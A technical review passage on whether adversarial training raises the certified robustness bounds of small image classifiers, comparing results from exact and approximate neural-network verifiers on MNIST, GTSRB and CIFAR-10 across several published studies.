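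Some researchers cite class overlap as a reason why certified accuracy has stayed well below ordinary accuracy on data sets such as CIFAR-10. The logic is sound, but the size of the effect is hard to measure. Estimating the overlap requires a model of how images are distributed across thousands of dimensions, and smoothing the data to build one can itself create overlap. There is also direct evidence against a low ceiling on robust accuracy at the usual radii. Yang and colleagues reported in 2020 that CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are all more than twice 8/255 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so some classifier could be robustly correct on every one of them. This doesn't settle the matter for unseen images, some of which are ambiguous even to people, but it makes class overlap unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. Overlap also can't explain a difference between standard and adversarial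 training, because the ceiling is the same for both.

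## Exact verification of small image classifiers

When a complete verifier finishes, there is no gap between the certified bound and the network's true robustness, so it gives the clearest test of whether adversarial training raises certified bounds. The most direct such test is by Bosman and colleagues (2025), who published bounds for the same architectures after standard, FGSM and PGD training. On fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, adversarial training raised the mean certified bound by a factor of two to nine. The results are weaker for convolutional networks, whose units each take input from only a small patch of the image, mainly because the verifiers often ran out of time.

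### Fully connected networks

Bosman and colleagues took 100 test images for each network, dropped any that the network misclassified, and gave the verifier one hour per query. For MNIST, they picked two of twelve architectures common in the verification literature: nn, which has 512 hidden units, and relu_4_1024, which has about 3,000. After standard training, these two had the lowest and the highest median bounds of the twelve. The two GTSRB networks have about 1,000 and 6,000 units.

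| Mean certified bound on test images | Standard | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST nn | 0.031 | 0.174 | 0.268 |
| MNIST relu_4_1024 | 0.073 | 0.223 | 0.290 |
| GTSRB 6_256 | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| GTSRB 7_1024 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.015 |

PGD training raised the proven tolerance of nn from about 3% of the brightness range to about 27%. The bounds for traffic signs are much smaller, at 0.008 (two steps of pixel brightness) and 0.027 (about seven steps).

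The bounds rose across the whole range of images, including those that were already fairly robust. Adversarial training raised the bound much less for the most fragile test image. The smallest bound was 0.007 for the PGD-trained versions of both nn and relu_4_1024, compared with 0.001 and 0.005, respectively, after standard training.

The standard version of nn is a weak baseline. Bosman and colleagues took it ready-made, and it classifies only 75.7% of MNIST test images correctly. The FGSM version, which they trained themselves with tuned settings, reaches 91.0%. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, so a gain of 15 points suggests that the original training was poor. A better baseline would probably not have closed the gap, though. Three of the twelve standard networks classify at least 99% of test images correctly, and none of the twelve has a mean bound above 0.073.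 (Another table in the same paper gives slightly lower test means for the standard versions of nn and relu_4_1024, 0.027 and 0.068, which would make the gains a little larger.)

The GTSRB comparison is better controlled, because the same team trained all three versions of each network. As is usual with adversarial training, accuracy on clean images fell, from 80.0% to about 61% on the 6_256 network. The means leave out misclassified images, so the three columns of the table cover different sets of images. A later section shows how the gains change if misclassified images count as zero.

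PGD training scores higher than FGSM training in the table, but on MNIST it also used a larger radius (0.3 against 0.2), which may explain much of the difference. On GTSRB, where both methods used 8/255, PGD's lead is only 0.004 on one network and 0.001 on the other.

### What the unanswered queries could hide

Where queries went unanswered, the true distortion could be anywhere between the recorded bound and the smallest ε at which the verifier found an adversarial example. Bosman and colleagues report the average width of this gap for each network, so readers can check whether the unanswered queries could account for the gains.

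On the fully connected MNIST networks, the bounds were very close to the true distortions. The average gap was 0.002 or 0.003, and the search moved in steps of 0.002. Adversarial training therefore made these networks more robust, as well as raising the bounds that a verifier could prove.

The same conclusion holds for the smaller GTSRB network. Its standard version had a mean proven bound of 0.008 and an average gap of 0.005, so its mean distortion was at most about 0.013. The adversarially trained versions had mean proven bounds of 0.023 and 0.027, so they would still have higher mean bounds even if every unanswered query on the standard network had ended in a proof.

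The larger GTSRB network fails this check. The standard version's mean distortion could be as high as 0.017, while the proven means after FGSM and PGD training are 0.014 and 0.015. Its certified bounds doubled, but verification alone doesn't establish that the network became harder to fool. The attack results make that likely. Under PGD at 8/255, the standard version classified 15.5% of images correctly, compared with 31.3% for the FGSM version and 38.5% for the PGD version.

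Unanswered queries can only lower a recorded bound, and they were more common after adversarial training. On nn, they affected the bounds of 5% of test images for the standard version and 35% for the PGD version. On the smaller GTSRB network, the share rose from 25% to about two thirds. The table above therefore probably understates how much adversarial training increased the true distortion, especially on GTSRB.

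### Convolutional networks and the training radius

The certified bound of convMedG, a convolutional MNIST network, depended heavily on the training radius. Its mean was 0.127 after standard training, 0.133 after PGD training at 0.1, and 0.288 after PGD training at 0.3. Training at 0.3 did not visibly reduce accuracy on clean images, which was 98.8%, compared with 98.6% after standard training.

The gain at 0.1 was probably tiny because standard training had already given a typical image a certified bound above 0.1. In the previous section's linear example, training on small attacks also raised the radius far less than training on large ones. If this explanation is right, training at 0.1 should mainly help images that started with bounds below 0.1. The minimum bound on training images did rise from 0.013 to 0.071, which fits, but a minimum over about 100 images is weak evidence.

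The certified bounds probably miss part of the gain from training at ε = 0.1, too. The verifier could prove only a 5% increase in the mean bound, but the network seems to have become considerably more robust. Nearly 99% of the searches on that network had unanswered queries between the last proof and the first adversarial example, and the average gap was 0.053. Its mean distortion could therefore be as high as 0.186, whereas the standard network's was at most 0.143. Accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.2 also rose, from 10.8% for the standard network to 40.6% for the one trained at 0.1 and 95.9% for the one trained at 0.3.

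On a smaller architecture, convSmall, the mean rose from 0.138 to 0.159 with PGD training. A third version, trained with DiffAI, reached 0.149. Bosman and colleagues count DiffAI as adversarial training, but it trains on an approximation of everything an attacker could do, so it is certified training in the sense used here.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of which of these convolutional results are statistically significant. One passage says that only convMedG trained at 0.3 improved significantly, and attributes the disappointing result elsewhere partly to the large gaps. A few lines later, the paper says that the means differ significantly from standard training for every network except the DiffAI version of convSmall. The two passages may use different criteria, since the first refers to box plots and the second to a t-test. The gain for convMedG trained at 0.3 is significant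 in both accounts, but it is unclear whether the differences for convMedG trained at 0.1 and the PGD version of convSmall are significant.

CIFAR-10 is harder still. For conv_big, a network with about 62,000 units, the mean bounds were 0.000 after standard training and 0.010 after both FGSM and PGD training. These means exclude images for which the verifier failed on every query, which were 22% of the standard network's images, 54% of the FGSM network's and 47% of the PGD network's. Counting those images as zero, the only bound proved for them, cuts the means for both adversarially trained networks to about 0.005. That is still higher than the standard network's mean, but little more than one step of pixel brightness.

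The low mean bounds reflect the verifier's limits more than the networks' robustness. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, or about 0.031, the two adversarially trained versions of conv_big classified 33% and 36% of images correctly, and the standard version 0.4%. An attack can overestimate robustness, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap between these results and a mean certified bound of 0.010. Bosman and colleagues judged the CIFAR-10 results too incomplete for further analysis, and they gave no mean bounds for their convolutional GTSRB networks, where the proven bounds were generally zero.

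### An earlier proof on a very small network

Carlini, Katz and colleagues first answered the same question in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), using a network small enough for the slow verifiers of the time. They trained two versions of an MNIST network with three layers of 24 units, one with standard training and one with PGD training. For each of ten test images and each of the nine wrong classes, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network choose that class. They ran the searches with Reluplex, the early complete verifier mentioned above, and ended each search once they had found the size of the smallest change to within 0.001.

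Reluplex ran 90 searches on each network. It completed 38 on the standard network and 81 on the adversarially trained one, with 35 searches completed on both. For those 35, the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.039 on the standard network and 0.165 on the adversarially trained one.

That is a factor of 4.2, or an increase of 323%. The paper gives the improvement from adversarial training as "423%", which confuses the ratio with the increase. In 7 of the 35 cases, the adversarial example was closer on the adversarially trained network, by 12.8% on average. The distances are longer than the minimum adversarial distortion defined earlier, because each is measured to a particular wrong class, while the minimum is the shortest distance to any of the nine wrong classes.

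The 35 shared cases also somewhat overstate the benefit of adversarial training. On the standard network, Reluplex tended to finish when the adversarial example was close. The mean distance was 0.038 for the 38 completed searches, but 0.061 for all 90 if the closest adversarial example found so far is used for each unfinished search.

The published figures allow a correction for this. The standard network's true mean over all 90 cases is at most 0.061, because every distance in that average is the distance to a real adversarial example. For the adversarially trained network, the 81 completed searches had a mean of 0.193, and counting the other nine as zero gives a lower bound of 0.174 over all 90. Adversarial training therefore multiplied the mean distance by at least 2.8, regardless of how the unfinished searches would have ended. The result is solid for ten images and 72 hidden units, and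 Carlini and colleagues believed it was the first proof that a defence designed without proofs in mind had increased robustness.

### Adversarial and certified training compared on one architecture

Tjeng and colleagues verified much larger networks on the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images. They report the adversarial error, the share of images that a network misclassifies or that have an adversarial example within ε. Two of their networks share a convolutional design with 4,804 hidden units and were trained for robustness at ε = 0.1, one with PGD attacks and the other with certified training.

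| Results at ε = 0.1 | PGD training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 0.96% | 1.89% |
| Adversarial error | 4.21% to 7.21% | 4.38% |
| Unstable ReLUs per image | 546 | 121 |
| Mean verification time | 136 s | 3.5 s |

The adversarial error of the PGD-trained network is a range because the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 3% of the images. If most of those images are robust, the two networks are about equally hard to fool. The PGD-trained network is also more accurate on clean images. Certified accuracy counts the unresolved images as failures, and is 92.79% for the PGD-trained network and 95.62% for the network from certified training. The verifier could therefore prove more with certified training, but these figures don't show whether it produced the more robust network.

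The table has no standard-training baseline, so it can't show whether PGD training raised certified accuracy. The results of Bosman and colleagues offer a rough substitute. Their best fully connected MNIST network with standard training had a mean bound of 0.073, so at least about a quarter of the images it classifies correctly must have a distortion below 0.1. The PGD-trained convolutional network fails on at most 7.21% of all images at that radius. The two networks differ in architecture and training recipe, but the comparison suggests a substantial gain.

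Tjeng and colleagues also verified a PGD-trained network with two fully connected layers of 200 units, and this time the solver resolved every image. The adversarial error was exactly 9.74%, against 9.03% found by the PGD attack. PGD training made this network resistant to more than the PGD attack, since an exhaustive search found adversarial examples for only another 0.71% of images. An earlier incomplete verifier had failed to certify 15.41% of images, more than a third of which are in fact robust.

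### Does adversarial training make verification slower?

The two direct comparisons of standard and adversarial training give conflicting results on verification time. Carlini and colleagues found the adversarially trained network much easier to analyse. Reluplex completed 81 searches on it against 38 on the standard network in the ℓ∞ norm, and 64 against 6 when they measured distance by the sum of all pixel changes. Bosman and colleagues found the opposite. The figures below cover searches on both training and test images, with hours given as CPU time for MNIST and GPU time for GTSRB.

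| Standard / FGSM / PGD | Queries that timed out | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST nn | 3 / 209 / 178 | 171 / 972 / 758 |
| MNIST relu_4_1024 | 40 / 548 / 227 | 932 / 1,639 / 925 |
| GTSRB 6_256 | 70 / 620 / 598 | 79 / 643 / 626 |
| GTSRB 7_1024 | 291 / 900 / 1,169 | 301 / 907 / 1,180 |

On nn, the standard network had only three time-outs. Adversarial training multiplied that number by 59 (PGD) and 69 (FGSM), but the share of queries that timed out was still only about 8%, up from about 0.2%, judging by the total and average running times. On relu_4_1024, PGD training made time-outs more than five times as common but left the total time almost unchanged.

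Part of the disagreement might come from different units. Carlini's team counted completed searches, whereas the table counts queries, and a single unanswered query can leave a search incomplete. But the results still move in opposite directions when both are converted to searches. The share of searches that ended without an unresolved gap rose from 42% to 90% in the 2017 experiment and fell from 95% to 65% on nn with PGD training.

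#### The radius of the queries

Most of the work in searching for a certified bound occurs near the value of ε above which the verifier finds adversarial examples instead of proofs. Bosman and colleagues report that the hard queries cluster there. Adversarial training raises this value. The hard queries lie around ε = 0.03 for the standard version of nn and around 0.27 for the PGD version. A larger region leaves more units unstable, as Tjeng and colleagues confirmed by counting them at increasing ε on three networks, so the solver has more cases to check.

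This explains the increase in time-outs without assuming that adversarial training makes a network harder to verify at any given ε. The explanation is incomplete, though, because time-outs should then have increased in 2017 too. The distances also grew fourfold there, but Reluplex finished more often. Carlini's team had expected the larger distances to lead to longer searches and wrote that they were still looking for an explanation.

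#### The number of units that switch

They tested one possible explanation, that adversarial training produced a network that relied less on its ReLUs switching on and off. Reluplex would then have fewer cases to consider. For each search, they counted the ReLUs that changed state between the original image and the adversarial example, and they found no statistically significant difference between the two networks.

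The test compares only two points, while a verifier has to account for every unit that could switch anywhere in the region around the image. The adversarial examples for the adversarially trained network were also about four times as far from the image. If a similar number of units switched over four times the distance, fewer switched per unit of distance, so the adversarially trained network may well have been closer to linear at any fixed radius. The experiment rules out a difference in the total number of switches between the image and the adversarial example, but leaves the broader explanation open.

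Other evidence suggests that unstable units matter. In the comparison of PGD and certified training above, the PGD-trained network had 4.5 times as many unstable units and took 39 times as long to verify. The solver could also rule out fewer wrong classes in advance, about three of the nine for the PGD-trained network compared with between six and seven for the certified one. Testing this explanation properly would require counts of unstable units for standard and adversarially trained networks at the same ε, which neither Carlini's team nor Bosman and colleagues published.

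#### Network size and the choice of verifier

The 2017 network had 72 hidden units, and nn has 512. Reluplex was an early proof of concept, while the later experiments used branch-and-bound programs with much better methods for ruling out cases before the search. Each Reluplex search also checked for only one wrong class, while the later queries covered all of them. The effect of training could depend on any of these differences, but none of them alone is a reason to expect adversarial training to help in one setting and hurt in the other. Running a modern verifier on the 2017 networks would separate the effect of the verifier from that of the network.

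#### Small and zero weights

Another candidate is sparsity, the share of a network's weights that are zero. Zero weights remove terms from the solver's equations and tend to narrow the range of values each unit can take. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, argue that adversarial training promotes sparsity. For a linear classifier, the adversarial loss contains the sum of the absolute weights, as the previous section showed, and penalising that sum (ℓ1 regularisation) is a standard way to push weights to zero. They also observed many sparse layers in adversarially trained deep networks. Sparsity could have helped Reluplex in 2017, although nobody measured it in those networks.

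Sparsity from adversarial training alone is not enough for larger networks, however. Xiao and colleagues trained a convolutional MNIST network on PGD attacks, tried to verify it at ε = 0.1, and then added one change to the training recipe at a time:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
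| With ℓ1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| With very small weights also set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| With rarely switching ReLUs also removed | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6 s |

The first row covers only 100 images because verification was so slow, even with a limit of one hour per image. The other rows cover all 10,000 images, with a limit of two minutes per image. ℓ1 regularisation raised certified accuracy from 19% to 82% despite the shorter limit, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Some of the increase could reflect greater robustness, but the fall in solving time suggests that most of it came from queries that the solver could now finish.

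This result changes how to interpret the earlier comparison by Tjeng and colleagues. Their PGD-trained convolutional network has the same design, and they also trained it with ℓ1 regularisation. Its certified accuracy of 92.79% therefore reflects both methods, and PGD training alone might have given a far lower figure under the same time limit. The same applies to their fully connected network. They write in a caption that adversarial training alone is enough to stabilise many of its ReLUs, but they list an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer in the training details.

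Certified training seems to avoid the problem. Bosman and colleagues counted 484 time-outs on the standard version of convSmall, 1,884 on the PGD version and 156 on the DiffAI version. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes a similar pattern for an incomplete verifier, which ran orders of magnitude faster on networks from certified training than on standard or PGD-trained ones.

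#### When proofs and robustness move in opposite directions

Xiao and colleagues then penalised unstable units directly. For each ReLU, they added the term −tanh(1 + l·u) to the training loss, where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on its input. The product l·u is negative when the range straddles zero and positive when it does not, so minimising the loss favours stable units. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a network trained with a strong version of this penalty had 16% as many unstable units as one trained without it. The solver verified it 65 times as fast, but its clean accuracy was one percentage point lower.

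On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a penalty of this kind raised the accuracy certified by a complete verifier with a two-minute limit from 7.09% to 20.27%. Accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. The true robust accuracy of the network trained without the penalty could be anywhere between 7.09% and 31.28%, so it may have been the more robust of the two.

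## Approximate certifiers applied to networks trained in different ways

Exact solvers run out of time on many adversarially trained networks, so researchers often use an incomplete verifier. They train the same architecture with standard, adversarial and certified training, run the same verifier on each version, and compare the robustness it proves. The results are hard to interpret because the verifier may underestimate one network's robustness more than another's.

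In the experiments that include a standard baseline and produce usable bounds, adversarial training nearly always raises the bounds, often to several times the baseline's. However, this increase is an unreliable measure of the gain in robustness, because it can understate or overstate that gain depending on the architecture and the verifier.

### The best that linear bounds can do

CROWN and similar methods enclose each ReLU separately between straight lines. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) examines how much tighter such bounds could get. For an unstable ReLU, the tightest convex shape is a triangle, in which the output is at least 0, at least the ReLU's input, and at most CROWN's upper line. CROWN replaces the two lower limits with a single line, which makes the calculation fast. Keeping both limits turns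 it into a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly.

Salman and colleagues proved that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can give tighter bounds than this linear program. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

The two-unit network from the first section shows how little the best relaxation may help. It is robust at every radius, and CROWN certified it up to 2.0 for k = 1 and 1.1 for k = 10. With the full triangle, the lower limit on the margin for ε above 1 is

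1 − k(ε + 0.5)(ε − 1) / (2ε)

which stays positive up to about 2.69 for k = 1 and 1.14 for k = 10. The bound on the second network has hardly moved.

On real networks, the method requires solving linear programs for every hidden unit and every image, which took Salman and colleagues more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They also ran a fast linear method from the same family as CROWN, and an exact solver with a one-hour time limit.

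### Certified accuracy with and without adversarial training

The most useful comparison by Salman and colleagues uses an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. They trained a separate PGD network for each radius and tested it at that radius. The table gives the share of test images that passed each check.

| Share of MNIST test images | Standard, ε = 0.03 | PGD, ε = 0.03 | Standard, ε = 0.05 | PGD, ε = 0.05 |
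|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial example found | 79.57% | 95.82% | 46.63% | 93.89% |
| Certified by the exact solver | 51.33% | 94.22% | 5.96% | 88.62% |
| Certified by the best linear relaxation | 34.30% | 89.96% | 2.05% | 76.71% |
| Certified by the fast linear method | 24.15% | 86.60% | 0.61% | 66.91% |

Adversarial training greatly increased certified accuracy under every verifier. At ε = 0.05, the best linear relaxation certified almost none of the images on the standard network and more than three quarters of them on the PGD-trained one. The PGD-trained networks were also slightly more accurate on clean images.

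The first two rows give limits on the true gain. At ε = 0.03, the standard network is robust on between 51.33% and 79.57% of images, and the PGD-trained one on between 94.22% and 95.82%. Adversarial training therefore raised true robust accuracy by between 14.7 and 44.5 points. The best linear relaxation shows a gain of 55.7 points, and the fast method shows 62.5.

Both figures exceed the largest possible true gain. At least 11 points of the gain under the best relaxation came from the verifier missing less of the PGD-trained network's robustness. The loose bound exaggerated the benefit of adversarial training here, although people often worry that loose bounds will hide it. At ε = 0.05, the true gain could be from 42 to 88 points, so the proven gain of 74.7 points may be too high or too low.

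The same calculation can be done for a network that Salman and colleagues trained using a fast linear bound. At ε = 0.1, the best linear relaxation certified 82.76% of images on that network and 38.41% on a PGD-trained network of the same design, a 44-point lead for certified training. The exact solver showed that the first network is robust on 85.55% of images and the second on between 65.63% and 83.75%. Certified training therefore improved robustness by between 2 and 20 points, and the rest of the 44-point lead, which is more than half of it, arose because the network is easier to certify.

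This comparison doesn't include a standard network at ε = 0.1, but a linear relaxation can't certify more images as the radius grows, so the results at 0.05 imply that it would certify at most 2.05% of images on that network. PGD training therefore raised certified accuracy from almost nothing to 38%, even at a radius where the bounds capture its effect poorly.

### Distances on ten images

Salman and colleagues also estimated the minimum adversarial distortion for ten MNIST images, using networks trained at ε = 0.1. They ran a binary search with each linear method to find a lower bound and with PGD to find an upper bound. They did the same for ten CIFAR-10 images, using networks trained at ε = 8/255. The table shows five of the fourteen networks, with bounds from the best linear relaxation.

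| Mean distance, standard / PGD training | Proven | Gain | Found by attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.019 / 0.086 | 4.6× | 0.053 / 0.155 | 2.9× |
| MNIST, deeper convolutional | 0.009 / 0.113 | 12.9× | 0.043 / 0.186 | 4.3× |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 100 units | 0.016 / 0.044 | 2.8× | 0.028 / 0.081 | 2.9× |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 500 units | 0.017 / 0.029 | 1.7× | 0.046 / 0.129 | 2.8× |
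| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.008 / 0.028 | 3.3× | 0.020 / 0.038 | 1.9× |

PGD training raised the mean proven bound on all fourteen networks. The proven distance increased more than the attack distance on all eleven convolutional networks and less on all three fully connected ones, though the difference was very small on the one with two layers. Architecture therefore seems to determine whether a linear bound overstates or understates the effect of adversarial training.

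Depth probably contributes to the gap between the proven and the attack distance, because errors build up from layer to layer. It can't be the whole explanation, because the nine-layer network had a median gap of 63% of the attack distance after standard training and 79% after PGD training. On the small convolutional MNIST network, the median gap was smaller after PGD training, at 44% compared with 61% after standard training. Salman and colleagues don't explain the difference.

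The ratio of two attack distances only roughly estimates the true gain, but upper and lower bounds together can show that there was one. On the small convolutional MNIST network, the true mean is at most 0.053 after standard training and at least 0.086 after PGD training, so PGD training increased it by a factor of at least 1.6. The range for PGD training lies entirely above the range for standard training on twelve of the fourteen networks. The ranges overlap on the two nine-layer networks, so the bounds can't rule out that the true mean stayed the same or fell there.

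The fast method would have been enough to compare training methods, because it underestimates the robustness of both versions of each network by a similar proportion. On the small convolutional network it gives a gain of 4.9, compared with 4.6 from the best linear relaxation. On the network with nine layers of 500 units it gives 1.6, compared with 1.7.

Certified training gave higher proven bounds than PGD training on all seven MNIST networks with available figures. Its advantage was again often larger in the proven bounds than in the attack distances. On a network with nine layers of 100 units, certified training gave a proven bound 2.9 times that of PGD training, but an attack distance only 1.1 times as large.

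Each of these means comes from ten images, so a few very robust images can dominate it. This may have happened on CIFAR-10, where the mean attack distance for one PGD-trained network was 0.115, nearly four times the training radius, and for another it was 0.038. The direction of the effect is consistent enough to trust, but the individual ratios are not precise.

Salman and colleagues also measured networks with random, untrained weights. On five of the six MNIST designs they tested this way, the median gap was largest without training, smaller after standard training and smallest after PGD training. The exception was the small convolutional network, where standard training widened the gap. PGD training thus often makes a network more suitable for linear bounds, even though its loss contains no term for this.

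### Bounds that treat the units together

A verifier can get past the convex relaxation barrier if it stops relaxing each unit separately. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, do this by rewriting a ReLU with incoming number z and output y as three conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0

The last condition forces y to be either 0 or z, and the other two select the right one. These conditions are exact but hard to optimise over because they contain products of unknowns. The method therefore replaces each product with its own variable and collects these variables in a matrix P. If the entries were true products, P would equal vvᵀ for some vector v. The method requires only that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w. This weaker requirement turns the problem into a semidefinite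 program, in which every local optimum is a global one.

P includes products of different units, so the condition on P links them. For example, let two inputs x₁ and x₂ each vary between −ε and ε, and let the quantity to bound be

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Its true maximum is 2ε. The linear relaxation gives a bound of 3ε because it bounds each ReLU separately. The semidefinite relaxation gives (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε. The semidefinite relaxation's advantage grows with layer size. For a layer of m units with d inputs and random weights of +1 or −1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear bound grows at least in proportion to md, while the semidefinite bound grows no faster than m√d + d√m.

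They tested the method on three fully connected MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, using 1,000 test images. One network had three hidden layers and was trained with PGD at ε = 0.3. The other two each had one hidden layer of 500 units and were trained with certified methods, one using a linear bound and the other using a bound on the network's gradient.

| Share of images not certified at ε = 0.1 | PGD training | Training on a linear bound | Training on a gradient bound |
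|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled by PGD (lower limit) | 9% | 18% | 15% |
| Semidefinite bound | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| Linear bound | 100% | 22% | 97% |
| Gradient bound | not applicable | 93% | 35% |

The linear bound certified no images on the PGD-trained network, while the semidefinite bound certified 82% of them. PGD training ranked last of the three training methods under the linear bound and narrowly first under the semidefinite bound. Because the architectures differ, the table doesn't show that PGD training is better than certified training, but it does show that a certified accuracy of zero under a linear bound can be due entirely to the verifier.

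The linear bound in this test could have been tighter. Like the semidefinite method, it used interval arithmetic to set limits on the hidden units, and with limits from a slower calculation it might have certified some images. The semidefinite method took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 for the linear program. It probably missed fewer robust images than the remaining gap of nine points suggests. The PGD attack left an average margin of 1.2 on uncertified images, compared with 4.5 on certified ones, so a stronger attack might have fooled the network on some of the uncertified images.

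None of the three networks had standard training, but the two-layer network of Salman and colleagues gives a rough baseline. After standard training, it was robust on at most 46.63% of images at ε = 0.05. Robustness can't rise as ε grows, so the same limit holds at ε = 0.1, and no verifier could certify 82% of images on that network.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), did include a standard baseline, but its certificate was too loose to be useful for this comparison. It covers networks with one hidden layer and uses the inequality

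worst-case wrong-class score gap ≤ gap at the clean image + ε · (largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient nearby)

where the gap is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one. To bound the gradient, the method lets every hidden unit's slope take any value between 0 and 1, without checking which slopes can occur near the image. The resulting limit is therefore the same for every image and covers even inputs that look like no digit at all. Adversarial training flattens the gradient near the training images, and a limit on the gradient everywhere gives it little credit for that.

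The results fit this explanation. At ε = 0.1, PGD fooled the adversarially trained network on 11% of test images, but the certified upper limit on its error was far higher. When a network was trained on the certificate, PGD fooled it on 16% of images, and the certificate proved that no attack could fool it on more than 35%. Raghunathan and colleagues concluded that their bounds were too high to be meaningful for networks in general. Comparing standard and adversarial training under this certificate would mostly measure its failure to give a useful bound for either.

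### Larger networks and the stability penalty

On networks with tens or hundreds of thousands of hidden units, verifiers often prove nothing after either standard or PGD training. Gowal and colleagues trained convolutional networks with both methods and with their own certified training on interval bounds. To avoid favouring interval training, they gave an exact solver ten minutes per image and then tried a linear program. They counted the image as a failure if neither produced a proof. A dash in their results means they obtained only trivial bounds within the time limit.

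| | Clean error | Fooled by PGD | Not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, standard | 0.65% | 27.72% | – |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, PGD training | 0.59% | 1.34% | – |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, interval training | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, standard | 16.66% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, PGD training | 20.33% | 75.95% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, interval training | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |

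PGD training made the MNIST network much harder to attack, even harder than the interval-trained one, but its certified accuracy remained trivial. The experiment includes a standard baseline, but it can't measure a certified gain because the PGD-trained networks have no usable bounds. It also can't show that the gain in robustness wasn't real, because the verifier's failure is consistent with almost any robust accuracy.

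The same happened on downscaled ImageNet images at ε = 1/255. PGD fooled the standard network on every image, the PGD-trained network on 70.03%, and the interval-trained network on 90.88%, but only the interval-trained network had a useful bound. Ranking by certified accuracy would therefore put the interval-trained network first because it was the easiest to certify, even though the PGD-trained network resisted attack on about three times as many images.

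Xiao and colleagues designed their ReLU-stability penalty for this situation, adding it to PGD training to reduce the number of unstable units. Gowal and colleagues list the published results for networks trained this way beside their own, so readers can compare the penalty with certified training at several radii.

| Fooled by PGD / not certified | PGD training with stability penalty | Interval training |
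|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 3.42% / 4.40% | 2.11% / 2.23% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 6.86% / 10.21% | 3.90% / 4.48% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 7.95% / 19.32% | 6.12% / 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 50.08% / 54.07% | 45.09% / 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 73.22% / 79.73% | 65.23% / 67.96% |

With the penalty, adversarial training produces networks with substantial certified accuracy, but on MNIST the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy widens from 1 percentage point at radius 0.1 to more than 11 at 0.3. Interval training did better on both measures in every row. Part of its lead may come from network size, because Gowal and colleagues report their best results from three architectures, the largest with 230,000 hidden units. Even so, the penalty only makes networks easier to verify, while interval training also gives training an estimate of how large the worst-case loss might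 be.

### A 2026 comparison with a current verifier

A recent paper appears to reverse this ranking on CIFAR-10. Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, compare standard, PGD and interval training using bounds from the α,β-CROWN family. Their abstract reports 94% certification for PGD training "at small perturbations" and negligible certification for interval training. The two figures come from different radii. The full results, each from 512 random test images, are:

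| CIFAR-10, share certified | ε = 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82% | 55% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| Interval training | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| PGD training | 94% | 90% | 80% | 67% | 58% |

At the radius where PGD training reaches 94%, standard training reaches 82% and interval training 78%. That radius is about a quarter of one step of pixel brightness, which is too small a change to save in an ordinary eight-bit image. The smallest radius in the table that allows a full step is 0.004, where PGD training reaches 80% and standard training 13%. If the percentages mean what they seem to, adversarial training produces a very large gain at that radius.

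The paper does not report clean accuracy, and without it the verified percentages are hard to believe. It counts an image as verified when the lower limit for the true class exceeds the upper limits for all other classes, so a network with 94% of images verified must classify at least 94% correctly. The networks are small, fully connected and reuse the same layers several times, yet Gowal and colleagues reached only 83% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard training of much larger convolutional networks. Deshmukh and colleagues may have left out misclassified images or certified the predicted class instead of the true one, and either choice could let a network score highly while misclassifying most images.

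The MNIST results have a more basic problem, because the certified share rises with the radius. Between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.06, it goes from 18% to 77% for the interval-trained network and from 30% to 63% for the PGD-trained network. A proof at 0.06 also covers 0.01, so the share of robust images can't rise with the radius. With 512 images, the standard error is at most about 2.2 points, far too small for chance to explain the increases. The verifier might have failed more often at the small radius for some technical reason, or the columns might not all refer to the same network. The standard network's 3% at ε = 0.01 is also strange, since the best linear relaxation certified 73.59% of images at twice that radius on the standard network of Salman and colleagues.

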